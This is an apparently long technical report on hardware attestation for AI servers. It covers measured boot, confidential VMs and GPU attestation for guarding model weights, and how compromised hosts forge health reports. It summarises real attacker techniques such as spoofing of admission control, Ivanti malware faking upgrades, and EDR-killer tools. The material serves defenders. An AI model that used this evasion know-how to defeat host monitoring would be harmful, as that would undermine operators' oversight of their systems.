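Sealing the disk key to an exact register value can lock out a server after a legitimate update. Suppose the operator installs a security patch and the new kernel's digest is 08b3. The register now ends at H(5e08 || 08b3) = 6d90 instead of the sealed value, so the TPM withholds the key.

The TPM command PolicyAuthorize avoids this by letting the operator tie the disk key to a public key instead of to f47a, so the encrypted disk key never has to change. The TPM releases the disk key if its registers satisfy a policy signed with the matching private key. Before the update, the operator computes 6d90 on a build machine, signs a policy that approves it, and ships the signature with the new kernel. When the server restarts, it gives the TPM the policy and the signature. The TPM checks the signature against the public key, checks that its own register holds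 6d90, and releases the disk key.

Whoever holds the signing key now decides which software can unlock the data. Wisehart allows either the node to hold the key and vet its own updates, or a central authority to hold it. The first option is simpler to run, but an intruder who takes over the node could then sign a policy for a kernel of their choice, which would undo much of the protection. Central signing looks better for servers that hold model weights.

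The operator also signed a policy for f47a, and unless something cancels that signature, an intruder could reinstall the old, vulnerable kernel and still unlock the disk. Google's process prevents this for machine credentials. When a kernel proves vulnerable, Google issues new credentials that only the patched kernel can unlock and revokes the old ones. It handles flaws in Titan's firmware similarly. Firmware of version X can obtain keys for version X and earlier but not for later versions, so the flawed firmware cannot open new credentials that Google seals to the patched version.

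On the blog Unmitigated Risk, Hurst ranks four approaches by strength of assurance. Exact matching is the strongest and the hardest to maintain, followed by a log policy and then signed baselines. Checking only the endorsement key is the weakest, because it identifies the hardware but not the software. He expects most organisations to combine approaches, for example by using exact matching for their most sensitive operations and signed baselines for large fleets.

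### Secure Boot and measured boot

People often confuse measured boot with Secure Boot, a feature of a server's firmware. With Secure Boot, the firmware holds a list of trusted public keys and runs a bootloader only if one of those keys verifies its signature. The bootloader normally applies a similar check to the kernel. If a check fails, the component does not run, much as in the AEGIS design of 1996. Measured boot does not block any component, whatever its hash is.

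Secure Boot has the advantage of blocking unsigned code before it runs, even on a machine with no network connection and no verifier. Under measured boot, an intruder's bootloader runs and can read whatever the operator has not sealed.

A signature shows only who approved a component, and attackers can obtain components with valid signatures. Keylime's guide describes an attack in which the intruder replaces the current bootloader with an older version that has a known flaw. An authorised vendor signed the old version, so the firmware accepts it. Revoking the vendor's signing key would stop the attack, but it would also stop many healthy machines from starting, which has made the problem hard to fix. A verifier can instead leave the old bootloader's hash off its list of accepted hashes.

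Wisehart makes the same argument about drivers. Measured boot relies on "signed measurements, not signed artifacts", so it can catch a malicious driver or rootkit even if the driver has a valid signature, provided that some stage measures the driver before it loads and the driver's hash is not among the reference values. If a supplier ships a poisoned driver and the operator builds it into the standard image, the operator will record that image's hash as correct, and every server will pass. The operator can still find the affected machines later, since each log lists what the machine loaded.

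Secure Boot and measured boot work well together. Secure Boot prevents crude attacks, and measured boot records its settings in PCR 7, so a verifier can refuse any server that has Secure Boot turned off.

### A known state or no access

In his July post, Wisehart argues that, barring extensive physical tampering, a fresh boot either leaves a host in a trusted state or fails and breaks trust in it. A restart would expose an intruder's changes to the kernel, bootloader or firmware, he says, so the worst the intruder could then do is make the machine unusable. According to him, an operator can prove that the host has the expected hardware, firmware, kernel and initial start-up image, and that it passed any further checks the operator defined. In some set-ups, the operator can also prove that the host has the expected root file system, which holds the installed programs.

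The argument is especially strong for AI clusters. *BpfJailer* (Wisehart, 2025), a conference talk Wisehart gave while at Meta, describes how AI training and executing prompts involve running untrusted code on a network shared with sensitive jobs. An operator of such a cluster cannot be sure what a finished job left behind. Restarting the node and attesting it before the next job gives the operator a defined starting point, which a clean self-report would not.

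Wisehart calls trusted boot the bedrock for other defences and leaves attacks after start-up to the EDR agent, so his scheme still uses self-reports. Once attestation shows that a machine started with an approved kernel, its reports are better evidence than those from an unmeasured host, although changes made after start-up can still falsify them. *One Layer of the Onion* (Lilly and Wisehart, 2026), a talk proposed for this week's Linux Plumbers Conference, likewise treats a measured boot chain as one of several protections, alongside signing, process isolation and encrypted memory.

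He writes that measuring every step of the boot process on every host in an organisation is "a tremendous undertaking" because it affects how the organisation builds and distributes its firmware, start-up images and kernels. He sees some benefit in the work itself, because it clears out old components and tends to reveal supply-chain problems that nobody had thought about. Those benefits may be real, but they do not help an operator who rents servers and has no control over their firmware.

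### What a valid quote entails

Suppose the nonce and the signature are correct, the log replays to the signed values, and every entry is on the operator's list. It follows that a TPM with the enrolled attestation key signed those values after the verifier chose the nonce. It doesn't yet follow that the eight-GPU server started the approved firmware, bootloader and kernel. That conclusion needs three more premises:

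- The TPM is genuine, and it is the one in this server.
- The code that made the first measurement measured honestly.
- Each approved component measures the next one before running it.

Enrolment and a good inventory support the first premise, and the hardware's design supports the second. The operator can check the third in advance by approving only bootloaders that measure the kernel. According to Keylime's guide, trust in what one layer recorded may depend on whether the layer that loaded it was judged trustworthy.

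Even if all three premises hold, the approved software may contain flaws, and the approved list may include a poisoned component. The registers also hold no record of a part that no boot stage measures. In Keylime's example, the whole hardware platform is assumed to be trustworthy because methods for authenticating individual components are not yet common.

A valid quote supports some of the three statements in the server's original report better than others. If the boot chain measures the root file system, the quote is good evidence that the machine started with the approved packages, but those packages are current only if the operator's list is up to date. The quote can also show that the approved image contains the firewall rules and the instruction to start the EDR agent, but not whether the firewall is still on or the agent is still running.

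## The case for attested enclaves that leave the host out

Attesting a whole host requires a list of approved values for everything it loads. Supporters of enclaves, another name for TEEs, want a much shorter list. They assume that an attacker may already control the host's operating system, or may even own the host, so they run the model inside the enclave. If the hardware works as designed, the weights stay protected even when the host's kernel is unpatched or its EDR agent has stopped.

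Manifold Labs, which rents out computing power, depends on this idea. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network where Manifold's customers run jobs on servers supplied by anonymous owners.

### A virtual machine that its host cannot read

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The *hypervisor* is the host software that creates virtual machines and divides memory and processors among them. It can normally read everything in their memory, but two features of server processors, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, prevent this. A virtual machine that runs under either one is a *confidential virtual machine*. The host still starts it and gives it memory and processor time.

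At launch, the hypervisor passes the processor the virtual machine's initial contents, mainly a small firmware image, and the processor hashes them to produce the *launch measurement*. The firmware then loads a kernel and a start-up image. Under TDX, it records their hashes in registers that work much like PCRs. Under SEV-SNP, the launch measurement can also cover the kernel and start-up image if the initial contents include their hashes.

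The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold, so an intruder in the host's kernel who reads that memory gets only ciphertext. The hardware also detects when the host corrupts the memory, remaps it or puts back an old copy, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

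To prove its state, the virtual machine requests a report from the processor. The report contains the launch measurement, the versions of the processor's own firmware, and whether debugging is on, since debug access would let the host look inside the virtual machine. On AMD chips, a built-in security processor signs the report with a key specific to the chip and its firmware version. On Intel chips, the virtual machine passes its report to a separate Intel enclave on the same host, which signs it with a key backed by Intel's certificates (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). In both cases, the verifier follows the certificates back to the chipmaker without using the host's TPM.

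The verifier also has to know that it is talking to the machine in the report, because every message passes through the host. Both kinds of report therefore include 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill as it likes. The workload generates a key pair inside the protected memory, takes the verifier's nonce n, and fills the field with a hash of the public key K and the nonce:

D = H(K || n)

The verifier computes the same hash from the key it received and compares it with D. If the host substitutes its own key K′, the verifier gets H(K′ || n), which differs from D, and the host cannot make the processor sign a new report for that virtual machine with a different value in it. If the hashes match, the verifier can encrypt a secret to K that only the workload can read. Spina and colleagues treat this as a separate check, made after the appraisal, that the client is connected to the platform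 identified in the report. Researchers have found flaws in how some connections implement this binding.

### The GPU's own report

A large model in use stays in GPU memory most of the time, so a confidential virtual machine alone would not protect it there. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and the Blackwell generation that followed have a confidential mode. Each of these GPUs has a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. NVIDIA states in a 2026 post on its developer blog that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host.

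Schambach and colleagues describe how attestation works on a Hopper GPU. When the GPU starts, it derives a fresh attestation key from measurements of its boot hardware and signs the public half with its permanent device key. A verifier, which can run inside the confidential virtual machine, sends a nonce. The GPU returns a report containing its measurements and the nonce, signed with the attestation key. The verifier checks the certificate chain up to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. It then reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads the matching *reference integrity manifests*, which hold NVIDIA's reference values. The GPU passes only if every measurement matches.

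The GPU and the virtual machine also agree on a shared key and encrypt what they send each other. The host can see the memory through which this traffic passes, but the driver puts only ciphertext there. On Blackwell servers, the GPUs also encrypt the traffic they send each other over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in the GPU's own memory, while Schambach and colleagues write that the GPU protects this memory by isolating it from the rest of the machine. Either method would stop a hostile kernel, but the difference would matter if someone physically opened the server.

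Two valid reports do not yet show that the processor and the GPU are in the same machine. Spina and colleagues would derive the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's, namely the hash of the workload's public key and the verifier's challenge, so that the verifier can recompute it and reject a report from another session. For a server with eight GPUs they require eight reports, and one failure fails the whole machine. Patidar and colleagues tie the two halves together by nesting the GPU report in the field that the virtual machine fills. (With only 64 bytes to spare, a hash of the report has to stand in for the report.)

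Under this arrangement, relying parties no longer have to trust the host's owner, but they have to trust the chipmakers more. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*, NVIDIA runs its attestation service as a cloud service, which holds the reference values for GPU firmware. A relying party that uses it trusts NVIDIA to make the chip, publish the expected measurements and judge the result. Spina and colleagues ask every deployment to disclose whether its evidence goes straight from the chip's certificates to the relying party or passes through a service that the cloud provider or chipmaker runs. They do not call either route better, since a company that already trusts its cloud provider loses little by relying on such a service. An end user who never chose the provider will usually want the direct route.

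### One release of the weights

Suppose a model developer lets the owner of the eight-GPU server run its model for customers but does not trust the owner. The developer gives the owner the encrypted weights and keeps the key with a *key broker*, a service outside the server that releases secrets only to machines that pass attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the sequence for a Kubernetes cluster.

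The developer builds and signs the container image that will serve the model, and writes a policy for the key. The parties then register reference values for the virtual machine, the container image, the GPUs and the rules that govern the running job. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee, the open-source software that does the checking. One of its services communicates with the servers and releases keys, another evaluates the evidence, and a third stores the reference values. By default, Trustee rejects any request without valid evidence from a TEE.

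When a customer needs the model, Kubernetes assigns the job to the server. Software called Kata Containers starts a small confidential virtual machine to run the job's containers, so the job never shares the host's kernel. An agent in the virtual machine requests the weights key from the broker. The broker sends back a nonce, and the agent collects evidence about the processor, GPUs, virtual machine, container image and rules. If everything matches, the broker sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel. The serving program then reads the weights into protected memory and starts taking requests.

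A server owner who wants the weights gains nothing by changing the host's kernel, and the broker would not detect the change because that kernel is not in the evidence. Putting a modified kernel in the virtual machine changes the measurements, so the broker withholds the key. If the owner switches one GPU out of confidential mode, that GPU's report fails verification. If the owner replays yesterday's successful evidence, the broker rejects it because the nonce does not match.

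It is harder to stop an administrator from opening a command line inside the virtual machine. A Kubernetes administrator can normally do this in any running container, and Schambach and colleagues point out that it works on a confidential virtual machine too. The administrator would then be a privileged user inside the protected memory, and neither the encryption nor the launch measurement would prevent it. NVIDIA's answer is a policy that limits which operations the host may request inside the virtual machine. The verifier checks this policy along with everything else. A developer who forgets to attach one may pass every other check and still have the weights stolen.

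Schambach and colleagues go further by having a kernel module in the virtual machine hash the AI program itself and sign the result. A separate service releases keys only to that program. They also disable the functions that would let an administrator dump the program's memory. Their protection depends on the virtual machine's kernel, which the launch evidence covers.

Patidar and colleagues release a key earlier, before the operating system has finished starting. Manifold encrypts a separate disk image for each server, computes in advance the TDX measurements it should produce, and stores them with the disk key. The start-up code sends a quote, and the disk stays locked if the measurements don't match. The broker also ties each virtual machine to the internet address of its first successful attestation, so an owner whose address changes has to request a new virtual machine. This makes it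 harder to copy the disk to another machine, but an address is weak proof of location.

### Weights too large to hash at boot

The launch measurement covers the virtual machine's software but not the weights, which can exceed 100 GB. Spina and colleagues argue that hashing the weights at start-up, as the Linux kernel can hash programs before running them, would take too long. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, put the time to hash a 100 GB model on the main processor at several minutes. A service that starts extra copies of a model when demand rises would face that delay for each copy.

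Spina and colleagues instead use *authenticated encryption*. The developer encrypts the weights in pieces, and the cipher computes a short tag for each piece from the key and the ciphertext. During decryption the program recomputes each tag and rejects the piece if the tags don't match, as happens when anyone has changed even one bit.

Authenticated encryption saves time by checking the weights while the virtual machine decrypts them, which it has to do anyway. Modern processors also have special instructions for the cipher. Asad and Grunseid found that one processor core can handle about 13.9 GB a second with AES-256-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption, or roughly seven seconds for 100 GB. The check also happens as the program loads the data. With a separate hash, an attacker might replace the file between the check and the load, a weakness that Spoczynski and Melara also raise.

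A correct tag shows that someone with the key encrypted this data, but it does not identify the model. If a developer used one key for two versions, the server's owner could supply the older one and every tag would match. Using a new key for each version prevents this, as does including the version number in the data the tag covers. A customer who wants to know which model is answering needs more, because the developer could encrypt any weights it chose. Spina and colleagues therefore recommend recording the resulting digest as evidence, and they list a signature over the model's files among their controls. They would also hash the system prompts and filter rules that restrict what the model does, which are small enough to measure when the program loads them.

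Spoczynski and Melara would keep hashing but move it to the GPU, which has far more memory bandwidth. They split the model into pieces, hash each piece, and combine the hashes in a tree, so that after a small update the GPU has to rehash only the changed parts. They say today's hardware is fast enough but can't yet provide the attestation, which requires a later version of TDX that gives the virtual machine a direct protected channel to the GPU.

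### The price in speed

Encrypting so many paths ought to slow the server, and published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to well over a third. In the table, a *token* is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.

| Measured by | Set-up | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200 GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 2.8% and 3.6% lower throughput in two sessions |
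| Asad and Grunseid | Same model and load, four GPUs | 1.5% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight GPUs, replies of only 256 tokens | 14.4% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, 8-billion-parameter model, serving software as shipped | 34–39% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s, two models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters | Steps 11–13% longer |
| NVIDIA | Blackwell Ultra server (HGX B300), 397-billion-parameter model, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% lower |
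| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, 8-billion-parameter model, 128 tokens in, 128 out | 35.0–62.8% overhead |

Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on the same server, which had two Intel Xeon 6767P processors, and changed only the confidential-computing settings between runs. They trace the slowdown to two sources other than the GPU's arithmetic, which runs at nearly full speed.

In confidential mode, each piece of work the processor gives the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which raised the time to submit it from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. vLLM, a popular serving program, submits about 185 pieces of work for each step of a reply. At about 12 extra microseconds each, that predicts a delay of roughly 2.3 milliseconds per step. On a real model, the step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase almost exactly as large as predicted. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step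 in advance and submitting it as one piece cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

A second fault in stock software explains most of the 34–39% loss. The serving program normally copies each new token back from the GPU while the next step is already running. Confidential mode forces the program to wait for the copy, which leaves the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate worker, along with the other patches, cut the loss on one GPU to below 1% in the main test. The loss was still 6.5% in one of ten further combinations of prompt and reply length.

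The overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to reduce. Encryption cut bandwidth between the B200s by 10–18% and made small transfers about four times slower. When a model spans several GPUs, they exchange a lot of data while reading a prompt and relatively little while writing each token. Encryption therefore slows short replies most, and it slows every step of training, which exchanges data constantly. The training overhead rose to 24% with a lower-precision number format, which shortens the arithmetic and so increases the share of time spent on communication.

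According to NVIDIA's post, inference in confidential mode reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. Only two of the 14 throughput results in its table reach 98%, and the average loss is just under 4%. Losses range from 1.0% to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192 tokens and from 2.0% to 7.5% with prompts of 1,024. NVIDIA says it also measured time to the first token, but it tabulates only throughput and the time for each later token. This leaves out the stage where Asad and Grunseid found the largest overhead.

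Both tests used serving software with patches for confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so both tests were run by interested parties, but their figures agree well for similar loads. The much worse figures from Schambach and colleagues fit the same explanation. They ran a small model on one GPU with short replies, which left little work over which to spread a fixed delay, and the loss shrank as they batched more requests. An operator could reasonably plan for a loss of a few per cent when serving a large model with tuned software, and 10% or more when training. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or the time a confidential virtual machine takes to start, which NVIDIA describes as typically a one-time delay.

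### Eight GPUs in one server, and more than one server

Ansari (2026) wrote in April in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support multi-GPU jobs, and concluded that TEEs suit small checks on a single GPU better than frontier training runs. NVIDIA's later post gives a limit of eight GPUs on the HGX B200 and B300, with encrypted NVLink.

NVIDIA is right about current hardware. Ansari took the statement from earlier work by Petrie and colleagues on the H100, which reported that NVIDIA had suggested adding the feature in its next generation. That generation is Blackwell, which includes the B200. Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight B200s in confidential mode, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software list configurations that attach several B200s to one virtual machine, on both AMD and Intel hosts. Patidar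 and colleagues also attach several GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, and their examples of suitable hardware include the H100.

Ansari's conclusion about frontier training is still persuasive, because those runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs and the supported limit is one server. Normally a network card reads a GPU's memory directly and sends the data to another server, but confidential mode blocks this technique, called GPUDirect RDMA. According to Asad and Grunseid, the data must instead go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to that server's GPU, with encryption between processor and GPU at each end.

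Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown across servers, but their other results suggest a rough upper limit on speed. The encrypted path between processor and GPU carried about 10 GB a second in one test and only 3.5 in another. A 400-gigabit network card, a common size in these servers, can carry 50 GB a second. Training methods that communicate rarely might tolerate the difference, but ordinary large-scale training would probably slow down a great deal. A standard called TDISP would remove this bottleneck by letting a GPU and a network card join the virtual machine's protected area directly, but the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system they tested. For now, the published results for confidential training cover one server, and extending it to several is an open engineering problem.

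This also limits what an inspector could learn. Ansari discusses how a developer could use TEEs to prove that it ran a particular safety evaluation, left out a forbidden dataset or stayed under a compute limit, without showing the inspector its code. A single server can now support proof that an evaluation was run, if the model fits on that server. Proving that a developer stayed under a total compute limit requires evidence from every server in the run, and from any that the developer did not mention.

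### What a user can check

So far the model's owner has been the one asking for proof. Users who send private text to a model have the opposite worry, and several AI companies have built services in which the user's device checks the server before sending anything.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too large for a phone or laptop. The device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in a public log can read it. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot quietly remove them. It also publishes the software images for production servers, so researchers can inspect the software listed in the log. Apple builds the server around its own chips, strips down the operating system, leaves out remote login and attests the whole machine. The design is closer to measured boot than to a confidential virtual machine on a distrusted host, with the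 important addition that outsiders can see the reference values.

Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, uses confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. The app checks the server's measurements against a log kept by a third party, and requests pass through another company's relay so that Meta does not learn the user's IP address.

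Google's Private AI Compute, also from 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI processors in what it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves, and a user's device verifies the service through attestation before connecting. Google designs the AI chips, runs the data centres and develops the models, so users have fewer independent parties to rely on than with Meta's combination of AMD, NVIDIA and an outside log. Apple's users are in a similar position, although researchers can examine the software images Apple publishes.

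Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design for keeping both prompts and weights encrypted everywhere except inside attested enclaves. It covers AI chips with a confidential mode and chips without one, which a protected program on the main processor would have to guard. Because the paper is a design, it gives customers no measurement to check, but it shows which components a future service would have to attest.

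If every device accepts only software in a public log, a company cannot serve most people an honest build and give one targeted user a build that copies the conversation, unless it logs the second build too. Users' protection still depends on someone examining the logged builds, and a hash alone gives researchers very little to examine.

### What the host still controls

The host's owner can always stop the work. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists refusing to schedule a job and terminating it among the risks its design does not cover. Schambach and colleagues leave out denial of service for the same reason. A developer worried about theft can tolerate this, because a stopped server does not leak weights, but a hospital that depends on the model's answers may not.

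The host also carries the job's network traffic. NVIDIA's architecture does not protect connections between applications, so a job has to encrypt that traffic and anything it writes to outside storage. The host can still see when messages pass and how large they are. Schambach and colleagues exclude from their threat model *side channels*, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing, though their software includes some defences. Physical attacks on the hardware are a further threat, and they affect whether the signed report can be trusted.

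An enclave also doesn't fix flaws in the software it runs. A flaw in the serving program can let a malicious prompt take over the program, giving the attacker access to the weights inside protected memory. NVIDIA tries to limit this risk by using a minimal operating system in the virtual machine. Measured boot has the same weakness, but an attack inside an enclave is harder for the operator to notice because memory encryption shuts out honest administrators as well as hostile ones.

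Spina and colleagues write that a cloud provider should have no view of the workload, and accept this as the purpose of the technology. The virtual machine's isolation protects the host as well as the tenant, whose code may be malicious. Some ordinary tools stop working in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA deliberately disables detailed GPU profiling to prevent leaks. An EDR agent on the host can detect little beyond the virtual machine's memory and processor use. To monitor the job itself, the operator needs the model owner's agreement to include an agent in the measured image.

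## Whether a compromised host can report itself healthy

The case for self-reports assumes that most hosts are honest. The dispute is about the others. Critics argue that an intruder can make a compromised host pass any check that its own software performs, and their argument has three steps:

1. Ordinary software on the host computes the report.
2. An intruder who controls the kernel decides what that software reads and what leaves the machine.
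3. The verifier receives only a message. Unless producing the message takes a secret that the intruder cannot use, the verifier cannot tell a true report from a copied one.

When the operator's assessment server sends the eight-GPU server a nonce n, a healthy host answers with R(n, s), where s describes a healthy state and R is the collector's calculation. The nonce prevents the intruder from replaying an old answer, but the intruder can copy s before changing anything and then run the collector's own program to compute R for the new nonce. The forged answer is bit-for-bit identical to the honest one, so no analysis of the message can distinguish them.

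Adding a key to R helps only if the intruder cannot use the key, which is why quotes need hardware. Without relying on a secret, the verifier could instead time the answer, in case forging it takes longer than computing it honestly, or check something other than the answer.

### Which intruders can forge a report

The first step holds for every adversary because self-reports, by definition, come from ordinary software. The adversaries differ at the second step.

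Malware with ordinary user rights usually cannot forge a host's health report, because it cannot change a collector that runs with administrator rights. SC Media's *Solving the lying endpoint problem* states that conventional malware generally cannot compromise a machine's integrity reporting, and that the problem arises mainly with *rootkits*, which modify the operating system to hide themselves. But malware with ordinary rights may not need to forge the report. A poisoned library that steals data from inside a job leaves the packages, the firewall and the EDR agent unchanged, so the report remains true even though the host is compromised.

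An intruder in the kernel can carry out every step, and so can an intruder in the BIOS, who can alter the kernel as it loads. Someone who controls only the BMC or a network card may leave the operating system alone, in which case the report is accurate but omits the parts they changed.

Among people with physical access, a technician who taps the memory has no reason to alter the host's report, but the server's owner already has administrator rights and can write any report without exploiting a flaw.

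### The lying endpoint

When a compromised host reports itself healthy, network engineers call it the *lying endpoint problem*. An endpoint is any device that connects to a network. In *Experts Point to Weaknesses in NAC Security*, Hines (2006) reported from the Black Hat security conference that researchers had identified many potential ways around admission checks, including those in Cisco's products.

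In March 2007, at Black Hat Europe, Michael Thumann and Dror-John Roecher of the German security firm ERNW showed that a computer could send false reports about its own state to Cisco's Network Admission Control (NAC) system. NAC relied on a program on each computer, the Cisco Trust Agent, to collect facts about it and send them to a policy server. According to Dark Reading's *Cisco's NAC Gets Hacked*, the researchers worked out how the agent communicated and built a tool that sent the policy server the correct answers. They also wrote a counterfeit plug-in that caused the server to register a computer as running Trend Micro's antivirus software. Thumann said they could have imitated any other security product.

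In *NAC@ACK*, the slides for a second talk that August, Thumann and Roecher (2007) blamed two design flaws. The server authorised clients without authenticating them, and it assessed unknown, untrusted clients by what they reported about themselves. They named the second flaw after Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars.

Cisco (2007) conceded that an attacker could spoof posture information, but replied that this did not defeat authentication, because people without valid credentials still could not enter if a customer also required users and devices to log in. The researchers' slides partly support this. They list no known outsider attack on the version of Cisco's system in which a switch makes each device log in before carrying its traffic, though they list one on each of the other two versions. For an insider, whose computer already has valid credentials, they list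 attacks on all three. MITRE's *CVE-2007-1800* (2007), the entry for this flaw in the public vulnerability catalogue, also notes that the attack might be limited to authenticated users and devices.

Cisco's reply is a good answer to attackers without credentials, but a compromised node in an AI cluster still holds the genuine credentials the cluster issued while the node was healthy. A successful login therefore doesn't show that the node is still healthy.

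According to the Network Access Control Interoperability Lab's *What is TCG's Trusted Network Connect?* (2007), the lying endpoint problem affects every admission system that relies on software alone. The Trusted Computing Group proposed to solve it with its own hardware, the TPM. Its design would send TPM measurements of the start-up sequence along with the usual health report. The document claims that even the stealthiest infection could not evade this check.

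Hanna, co-chair of the group's working party on network access, made the same case in *Preventing NAC Attacks*. He explained that most rootkits modify the operating system to hide their files from other software, and that security software on the same machine finds these rootkits only when they have bugs. The group had an interest in promoting the TPM, but Thumann and Roecher had reached the same diagnosis without such an interest. In March 2010, *tNAC*, by Bente, von Helden and colleagues, presented a prototype that added a TPM quote to an exchange that also checked antivirus software and open ports.

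### Intruders who deceived real defenders

The ERNW tool was a demonstration, but incident reports describe intruders who did similar things to real victims. Those victims' machines would have produced each of the three statements in the GPU server's report.

A compromised host can falsely report that its packages are current. *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie et al., 2025) describes attacks on gateways that let remote staff into a company's network. When an administrator tried to upgrade an infected gateway, the malware blocked the upgrade and displayed a convincing fake progress bar. The gateway then reported the new version number while still running the old software. MITRE ATT&CK's entry on the malware, *PHASEJAM* (2026), classes this as data manipulation. A patch collector that read the version number would have recorded the gateway as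 up to date.

The gateway also had an integrity checker, which compared its files with a list of expected hashes. The intruders added the hashes of their altered files to the list, and another of their programs signed the altered list with a new key it had made. Even so, Ivanti, which makes the gateway, and its customers discovered the campaign partly through the checker's warnings and partly through other monitoring tools. Much of measured boot's advantage over this kind of checker is that the verifier keeps the reference values off the machine being checked.

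The checker had performed worse a year earlier. In *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* (2024), CISA and its partners reported backdoors on gateways where the tool had found no mismatched files. Both the version built into the gateway and the external version missed them. TechTarget reported that Ivanti had released the external version after attackers manipulated the internal one. CISA also found signs that intruders had removed evidence by overwriting files and restoring the gateway to a "clean state".

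In a laboratory test, CISA kept control of a gateway through a factory reset while the checker showed a clean installation. It concluded that, without returning the device to the manufacturer, nobody can establish a root of trust on a device whose software can modify its own validation tool. Ivanti replied that the laboratory technique does not work in live environments, that nobody had observed an intruder surviving a reset, and that the checker is still useful alongside other tools. This is a reasonable objection to the reset finding, but it does not explain the backdoors CISA found during real incidents.

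A true report that the firewall is on can still mislead. In the 2025 attacks, the intruders added their own firewall rules to stop the gateway from sending logs to outside servers. A collector that checked only whether the firewall was running would have reported no problem. Comparing every rule with the approved list would have caught the change, but only if the kernel returned the true rules.

Attackers interfere with the agent's status more often than with anything else a host reports about itself. Ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, now routinely use *EDR killers*, tools that disable security agents before the encryption starts. Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks* reports that ESET, a security company, has tracked nearly 90 of them in use. In June, ESET (2026) described a gang called Gentlemen that develops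 such tools and gives them to its affiliates. The main one targets more than 400 processes across roughly 48 security products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GentleKiller Framework Disables Victims' Security Software* (2026). MS-ISAC's *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026), a threat brief for US state and local governments, describes another large gang, Qilin, using such a tool.

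Most of these tools stop the agent, so a truthful collector would report the failure. But ESET's *EDR killers explained* notes that some suspend the agent or block its communication instead. The agent's process still exists, so a collector that only looks for the process will find it.

Some attackers also fake the agent's appearance. Cocomazzi and Pirozzi's *Black Basta Ransomware* describes custom tools that one ransomware gang used to evade security agents. One tool displayed a false Windows Security window and icon with a "healthy" status, even when Microsoft's antivirus was off (also covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Basta Ransomware Attacks Linked to FIN7 Threat Actor*). This deceived the person at the screen but would not by itself have deceived a remote server.

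MITRE ATT&CK's *Modify or Spoof Tool UI* advises defenders to compare the health a tool reports with the actual state of its processes. This comparison detects a fake status window, but it fails against an intruder in the kernel if the reported health and the process state both come from the same host.

### What a healthy report is worth

How much a healthy report should reassure an operator depends on how many intruders bother to forge one. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 1% of hosts are compromised, and that 98% of clean hosts report themselves healthy, while the other 2% have a missing patch or a broken collector. Let f be the share of compromised hosts that report themselves healthy. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a host with a healthy report is compromised is:

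P(compromised | healthy) = 0.01f / (0.01f + 0.99 × 0.98)

In a fleet of 10,000 hosts, 100 are compromised, and 9,702 of the 9,900 clean ones report themselves healthy.

| Compromised hosts that report healthy | Compromised among all healthy reports | Risk after a healthy report | Risk after an unhealthy report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 of 9,802 | 1.02% | 0% |
| Half | 50 of 9,752 | 0.51% | 20% |
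| One in five | 20 of 9,722 | 0.21% | 29% |

If every intruder forges, the risk after a healthy report is about 1.0%, slightly higher than before the operator asked, because clean hosts sometimes fail the check and forgers never do. If only one in five forges, the risk falls to about 0.2%, and an unhealthy report becomes a strong reason to investigate. The 20 compromised hosts that remain are those whose intruders forged the report, so a healthy report protects the operator only against careless intruders.

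A host that forges one report will forge later ones too, so requesting reports more often adds no evidence about whether it is compromised. The ability to report at any time is an advantage only when the host is honest.

Nobody knows the value of f. The popularity of EDR killers suggests that many criminals don't mind being detected when they disable the agent, since ransomware needs only a short period without protection before the attack becomes obvious anyway. But incident reports cover only the intrusions that someone noticed, and a successful forgery may go undetected. The value also depends on what a healthy report unlocks, because people who want model weights have a reason to forge a report that unlocks them.

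The formula treats the 1% as fixed, so it leaves out one benefit of self-reports. If they get vulnerable machines patched sooner, fewer hosts become compromised. This benefit comes from fixing honest hosts, so it does not depend on intruders being careless.

### Timing the answer

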